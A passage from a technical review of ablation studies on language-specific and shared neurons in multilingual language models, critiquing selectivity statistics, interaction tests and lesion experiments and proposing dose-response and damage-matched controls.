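The Chinese losses are much larger than those from LAPE neurons. On one Chinese sentence that the paper shows for Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised NLL by an average of 10.7 nats per token, with an increase on essentially every token. On an English sentence, the average increase was 0.5 nats. A model that guessed evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would have an NLL of 11.8 nats per token. Unless the Chinese sentence was unusually easy for the intact model, the damaged model must have done about that badly or worse. It may have been giving high probability to something other than the next Chinese word.

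Chinese selectivity averages about 2.5 in the seven Qwen models and 7.3 in the other ten. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, probably trained it on a larger share of Chinese, so Qwen's low average resembles the weak selectivity of English in most of the models. The gap between Qwen and the other models also casts doubt on Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that language neurons matter more in larger models. They compared three models from three different families, and the smallest was a Qwen. Within the Qwen3 family, the audit found no steady rise in selectivity with model size.

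### How much the intervals cover

With only twelve test sentences, this kind of interval for an average is typically about 15 percent narrower than the standard one, so a borderline result such as Gemma's 0.3 may not be significant. The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty because they vary the test sentences but keep the selected neurons fixed, although a different 32 sentences might have led to a different set of neurons. The t-tests by Verma and colleagues had a similar omission.

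English selectivity in Llama-3.1-70B is −4.2 nats, which would mean that switching off the English neurons harms Chinese far more than English. The result isn't significant, but for an estimate this large to have an interval that includes zero, the interval must be very wide. Twelve sentences are probably too few to tell whether the effect is real.

### The interaction test

Comparing two languages under one set of neurons has another weakness, which Wu and colleagues address with an interaction test. Suppose Chinese is more fragile than English, so that almost any intervention hurts it more. The following invented figures show rises in NLL.

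| Neurons set to zero | Chinese text | English text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese set | 9 | 1 |
| English set | 5 | 2 |

Chinese selectivity is 9 − 1 = 8 and English selectivity is 2 − 5 = −3, so the English neurons seem to belong to Chinese. But English loses more from its own set than from the Chinese set, and so does Chinese. The interaction adds the two selectivities:

$$I=(9-1)+(2-5)=5 .$$

If Chinese were even more fragile and lost 3 more nats in both rows, Chinese selectivity would rise by 3 and English selectivity would fall by 3, so their sum would still be 5. The interaction therefore removes the part of the damage that comes from one language being easier to harm.

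The interaction is positive and significant in all 17 models, even though only five pass both separate tests. This is good evidence that the two sets do different things, but weaker evidence that each set is specific to its language, because one large effect can make the interaction positive by itself. If the English set in the example damaged English by only 0.5 nats, less than the Chinese set does, the interaction would still be 3.5. Wu and colleagues conclude that each set hurts its own language more than the other one in every model, which goes too far because seven of their 17 estimates for English have the opposite sign.

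The interval for the sum combines the two separate intervals as if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, because both intervals come from the same 12 sentences. A sentence that is especially fragile in Chinese raises Chinese selectivity and lowers English selectivity, so these errors partly cancel in the sum. The combined interval may therefore be too wide, which would make the evidence for the result slightly stronger than it looks.

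### What changes when the ranking changes

In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with neurons ranked by how much their peak activation differed between the two languages. Selectivity was now significant in seven of the nine models for Chinese and in seven for English. The earlier asymmetry between the languages had therefore disappeared, although the researchers describe it as reversed. The change for English is still large, since at most five of the nine models can have passed the test for English under the first ranking.

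They explain the discrepancy by the distinction between firing and being needed. This explains why the two rankings choose different neurons, but not why the damage to English looks more selective when neurons are ranked by firing. One possibility is that the models also use some of the neurons they need for English to process Chinese, as Zhao and colleagues' results for the middle layers suggested. A ranking by need would then favor those shared neurons, and zeroing them would harm both languages. Neurons that fire mainly on English would be less useful for Chinese, so zeroing them would do smaller but more selective damage. The sizes of the losses under the second ranking would help test this, but the paper reports only how many models passed.

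The gradient score may also miss English neurons like those in the overlap study, many of which have activations close to zero on English. The score multiplies the gradient by the activation, so it is near zero for these neurons however much the model depends on them staying inactive. Zeroing them also does little harm, so the test would miss them even if the score selected them. Wu and colleagues name mean replacement and a larger set of sentences as ways to strengthen the test. Using each neuron's mean activation on other languages, instead of zero, for both the scoring and the intervention would show whether these 12 models lack English-selective neurons or whether zero is the wrong value for finding them.

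## Language-specific and shared neurons removed in the same model

Random controls cannot show whether a set of neurons is specific to French or needed in every language. The set's small size doesn't show that it is specialized either, since switching off three neurons was enough to make a model collapse in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. Two studies remove both language-specific and shared components from the same model, so the loss of one language can be compared with general damage.

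### Neurons for one language, several or all

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) divides neurons into three types. Like LAPE, its method starts from each neuron's activation probability in each language, which is how often the neuron's gate exceeds zero. The paper uses ten languages. A neuron counts as highly active in a language if its activation probability there is in the top 5 percent of all activation probabilities in the model. Language-specific neurons are highly active in one language, language-related neurons in two to nine, and general neurons in all ten.

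Since LAPE tends to pass over neurons that serve several languages, the team lowers the score of neurons that fire often and keeps the 1 percent with the lowest scores:

$$\mathrm{score}=-\sum_k p'_k\ln p'_k-\lambda\max_k p_k .$$

Suppose neuron V has an entropy of 1.5 and fires on at most 55 percent of tokens in any language, while neuron W has an entropy of 1.7 and fires on 90 percent of tokens in four languages. LAPE ranks V first because its entropy is lower. With $\lambda=1$, the scores are $1.5-0.55=0.95$ for V and $1.7-0.90=0.80$ for W, so W comes first. A very large $\lambda$ would also select neurons that fire often in every language, so the team chooses a value that excludes them.

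They tested MistralMathOctopus-7B, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on mathematics problems in several languages. They selected the neurons using solutions to MGSM problems instead of encyclopedia text, then measured accuracy on MGSM as well. A "Thai" neuron may therefore partly be a neuron for Thai arithmetic. About 81 percent of the language-specific neurons and 92 percent of the language-related ones were the same when selected using a second collection, MSVAMP, but it also consists of arithmetic problems.

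An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right number in the right language. A lower score could therefore come from answers in the wrong language, mistakes in the arithmetic, or both.

### Three nested deactivations

For each language, the team switched off first its specific neurons, then its specific and related neurons, and finally its specific, related and general neurons. They describe this only as "deactivating" the neurons, which probably means setting them to zero, since the paper follows Tang and colleagues. The table gives normal accuracy in percent and the changes in percentage points. "Others" is the average change in the other nine languages, calculated from the paper's figures.

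| Language | Normal accuracy | Specific off, target | Specific and related off, target | Specific and related off, others | All three off, target | All three off, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.6 | 0 | −1 | 0.0 | −12 | −17.2 |
| Russian | 59.2 | −3 | −42 | −1.7 | −48 | −17.4 |
| Spanish | 62.8 | +1 | −4 | −0.3 | −26 | −17.6 |
| French | 56.8 | −6 | −15 | −1.4 | −25 | −18.2 |
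| German | 61.2 | −5 | −18 | −1.0 | −34 | −16.7 |
| Chinese | 59.6 | −1 | −38 | −4.3 | −44 | −18.9 |
| Japanese | 55.6 | 0 | −53 | −6.0 | −54 | −21.8 |
| Bengali | 43.6 | −9 | −36 | −9.3 | −38 | −24.2 |
| Thai | 53.2 | −22 | −52 | −4.9 | −54 | −24.3 |
| Swahili | 50.4 | +1 | −2 | −0.9 | −33 | −18.4 |
| Average | 57.8 | −4.4 | −26.1 | −3.0 | −36.8 | −19.5 |

Thai's final loss is slightly larger than its normal accuracy, so the two figures must come from slightly different runs.

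Switching off only the language-specific neurons has little effect except in Thai and perhaps Bengali. Scores in languages other than the target change by −3 to +4 points, which suggests how much scores vary by chance. The losses of 5 and 6 points in German and French are only just outside that range.

Switching off the language-related neurons along with the language-specific ones raises the average loss in the target language from 4 points to 26, while the other languages lose only 3. The model loses none of its Japanese when only the Japanese-specific neurons are off, but nearly all of it when the related neurons are off too. Most of the language-selective damage in this model therefore comes from neurons that several languages share.

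Some of the increase may come from the larger number of neurons switched off. The paper lists an average of 613 specific and 2,006 related neurons for each language other than English, and the experiment has no control using randomly chosen neurons. The counts are also doubtful. A specific neuron belongs to only one language, so these averages imply about 5,560 specific neurons in total. That is 1.2 percent of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, although the method is supposed to select only 1 percent for the specific and related types combined. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) reported the same counts in a preprint with the same title, but there they kept the lowest 5 percent, so the sets in the later accuracy test may have been smaller.

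The preprint measured perplexity with only the language-specific neurons switched off, and then with both the specific and related neurons off. Both times, perplexity rose most in the language whose neurons were off, and it rose more when the related neurons were included. The later paper still describes its main figure partly in terms of perplexity, but the figure shows accuracy.

### Damage to a group of languages

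Switching off one language's related neurons has a small average effect on other languages, but it causes large losses among four languages. The team nevertheless concludes that the effect on other languages is not significant.

| Specific and related neurons off | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Thai | Mean of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −38 | −19 | −4 | −15 | −0.2 |
| Japanese | −23 | −53 | −6 | −29 | +0.7 |
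| Bengali | −3 | −32 | −36 | −40 | −1.5 |
| Thai | −2 | −20 | −18 | −52 | −0.7 |

Thai loses more points than Bengali when the Bengali set is removed, although Bengali loses a larger share of its lower starting score. The link between Chinese and Japanese is unsurprising, because the overlap study found that they share neurons in Llama. But Bengali and Thai are not related to each other or to Japanese, and each has its own script.

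None of the four languages uses Latin or Cyrillic letters, which may be what connects them. The languages written in Latin letters lose at most 5 points when another language's specific and related neurons are switched off. Tokenizers often split text in scripts like those of the four languages into small pieces, and some of the shared neurons may help the model put these pieces together. The researchers didn't test this, but it would fit Verma and colleagues' evidence that many language neurons respond to script.

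### What the general neurons add

The English row comes close to showing the effect of the general neurons alone. Switching off English's specific and related neurons hardly changes accuracy in any language, so nearly all of the loss in the last step must come from the general neurons. As expected from general damage, the losses are of similar size across languages, with English losing 12 points and the others between 13 and 24.

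Switching off the general neurons as well lowers accuracy by another 16.5 points in the other languages and 10.7 in the target language, averaged over all ten tests. The target's drop is smaller partly because Japanese and Thai had almost no accuracy left to lose. When the target is one of the five languages that still had most of their accuracy (English, Spanish, French, German and Swahili), it loses another 18 points, about as much as the other languages.

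Switching off the last set of neurons damages the target languages most, but it is also less selective than switching off the second set. The average loss in the target languages grows from 4 to 26 to 37 points across the three sets, while the ratio of target-language damage to other-language damage falls from about 9 to 2 in the last step.

Removing both sets of neurons hurts Swahili more than the sum of their separate effects. Swahili loses 2 points without its own specific and related neurons and, judging by the English row, about 16 without the general ones. Without both, it loses 33. The model may use general neurons to compensate for missing Swahili ones. However, Swahili also loses 33 points when the general neurons are switched off together with the Thai set, even though switching off the Thai set alone does not harm Swahili. Losing the general neurons may therefore make the model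 more vulnerable to several kinds of further damage.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the general neurons include many English neurons that the model uses for almost every language. This would fit the English losses in the middle layers of Zhao and colleagues' models. Removing the general neurons hurts English more than removing the neurons assigned to it, but English still loses fewer points than any other language when the general neurons are removed. The test therefore provides no evidence that the general neurons are particularly English.

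Training can also change how many neurons there are of each type. The team trained the model further to prefer non-English solutions that a translation model scored as closer to its English ones. Afterwards it had 486 fewer language-specific neurons and 971 more general ones. This fits Sarasua and Saralegi's idea that a model needs fewer specialized neurons as it gets better at a language.

### Removing individual weights

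Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) remove individual weights rather than whole neurons in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. A feed-forward neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models they tested, has more than 10,000 weights, so setting 1 percent of a layer's weights to zero can weaken thousands of neurons without switching any of them off.

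To find out which parts of a model matter for predicting brain activity, the team used the models' internal vectors to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They then repeated the predictions with damaged, or "lesioned", versions of six base models from the LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families.

To decide which weights to remove, they fine-tuned each model separately on novels in the three languages, such as *Jane Eyre*, *Dream of the Red Chamber* and *Les Misérables*. During this training they recorded how sensitive the loss was to each weight. The importance of weight $\theta_i$ for language $L$ is

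$$I_L(\theta_i)=|\theta_i|\sum_t\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_L}{\partial\theta_i^{(t)}}\right| ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_L$ is the loss on text in that language and $t$ counts the training steps. A weight scores high if it is large and small changes to it often affect the loss. The scores of all the weights make up an importance map for each language.

For the shared "core", the team added the three languages' scores and took the weights with the highest sums. For the French-specific set, they gave each weight a rank from 0 (least important) to 1 (most important) in each language and calculated

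$$S_{\mathrm{French}}=P_{\mathrm{French}}-\max(P_{\mathrm{English}},P_{\mathrm{Chinese}}) .$$

They set the top 1 percent of weights by each measure to zero, choosing them separately for each layer and type of matrix. This gave each model one core lesion and three language-specific lesions.

The two rules select weights of very different importance. In an invented example, weight A ranks at 0.999 in French, 0.990 in English and 0.985 in Chinese, while weight B ranks at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Their French-specific scores are 0.009 and 0.50, so the French-specific rule selects B over A, although the model depends far more on A, even in French. The core lesion is defined as removing the weights with the highest total importance, so it should do more damage than the other lesions regardless of how the model divides its processing between languages.

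A high sum also does not guarantee that a weight matters in all three languages, because a weight scoring 90, 0 and 0 ranks above one scoring 25, 25 and 25.

*Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a language's region to exclude any weights that also belong to another language's region. The researchers removed the regions for Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese from LLaMA-2-7B, one at a time, and measured perplexity in 11 languages after each removal. They report that the model lost competence in the language whose region was removed and wrote repetitive nonsense.

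### A perplexity of nearly four million

The core lesion raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, an increase of 13.2 nats. That is about 25 times the perplexity of guessing evenly among the model's roughly 152,000 tokens, so the lesioned model must be giving high probability to the wrong tokens.

The test text, WikiText-2, is in English, so this number doesn't measure the effect on Chinese or French. The team also trained classifiers to recover features such as sentence length and grammatical structure from the model's internal vectors. These classifiers became less accurate in all three languages after the core lesion, which is better evidence of general damage.

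For the language-specific lesions, Cui and colleagues write only that the impairments were more selective and left the model working overall. They give no perplexity for these lesions or for the random control they used in the brain predictions. The brain predictions show some selectivity. In the example the team presents, removing a language's weights most harmed predictions for native speakers of that language. But these predictions are only an indirect measure of whether the model has lost its French. Perplexity in all three languages after each lesion would measure the loss directly.

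The core lesion reduced the correlation between predicted and real brain activity by about 60 percent. Cui and colleagues caution that, because perplexity was so high, some of this drop may reflect general corruption of the model's internal vectors rather than the loss of anything specific to language. Removing random weights controls for the number removed but not for how badly the model is damaged, so they propose two further controls, which would be equally useful in studies of language neurons.

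### Varying the dose

In a dose-response test, the experimenter removes more neurons at each step and records the damage. To test French neurons, the experimenter could rank all neurons once by how selective they are for French, then zero the top 0.05 percent, the top 0.1 percent and so on. Each step would measure the rise in NLL on the same texts in French and several other languages, and would be repeated with several random sets of the same number of neurons. The table gives invented results, in nats, for two rankings.

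| Neurons zeroed | First ranking, French | First ranking, others | Second ranking, French | Second ranking, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.2% | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

With the first ranking, French gets worse well before the other languages. With the second, all languages get worse together from the start, which suggests general damage. Testing only the 1 percent dose would give a ratio of 2.5 for the first ranking and hide how selective its top neurons are.

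To avoid adding less selective neurons at each step, the experimenter can instead keep the same neurons and change how far their activations move:

$$a_j\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,a_j+\alpha c .$$

Here $c$ is the replacement value, such as zero or the foreign mean, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 (no change) to 1 (full replacement). A sudden jump in the loss near $\alpha=1$ would suggest that the model still works with a weaker French signal but fails when the signal disappears or becomes misleading.

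### Matching the overall damage

The second control matches sets by total damage instead of by size. As an invented example, suppose that zeroing a set of French neurons raises NLL by an average of 0.20 nats over seven languages. The experimenter would then resize a random set and a set of general neurons until zeroing each one also raised NLL by an average of 0.20 nats. In this example, the three sets differ in how the damage is distributed across the languages.

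| Neurons zeroed | Size of set | French | Each of the other six | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 500 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| General | 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random | 20,000 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.20 |

Removing the random set of neurons harms French twice as much as it harms the other languages, so French must be somewhat easier to damage in this model. Removing the French set harms French 22 times as much as it harms the others, and French being easier to damage cannot alone explain that difference.

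The lesions should be matched at a mild level of damage, because once a model does worse than guessing in every language, as Qwen2.5-7B apparently does after the core lesion, two lesions can produce similar scores even if they removed different things. For the core weights, this would mean zeroing far fewer than 1 percent, just enough to raise average perplexity over the three languages as much as the French-specific lesion does.

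The accuracy figures from Zhang, Lai and colleagues allow a rough comparison of this kind. Switching off the Bengali-specific and Bengali-related neurons lowers accuracy by an average of 12 points over all ten languages, and switching off the general neurons, again judging by the English row, lowers it by about 17. Removing the general neurons lowers accuracy by at least 12 points in every language. The losses from removing the Bengali set are concentrated in Bengali, Thai and Japanese, which drop more than 30 points each, and Russian, which drops 10. None of the other six languages loses more than 3.
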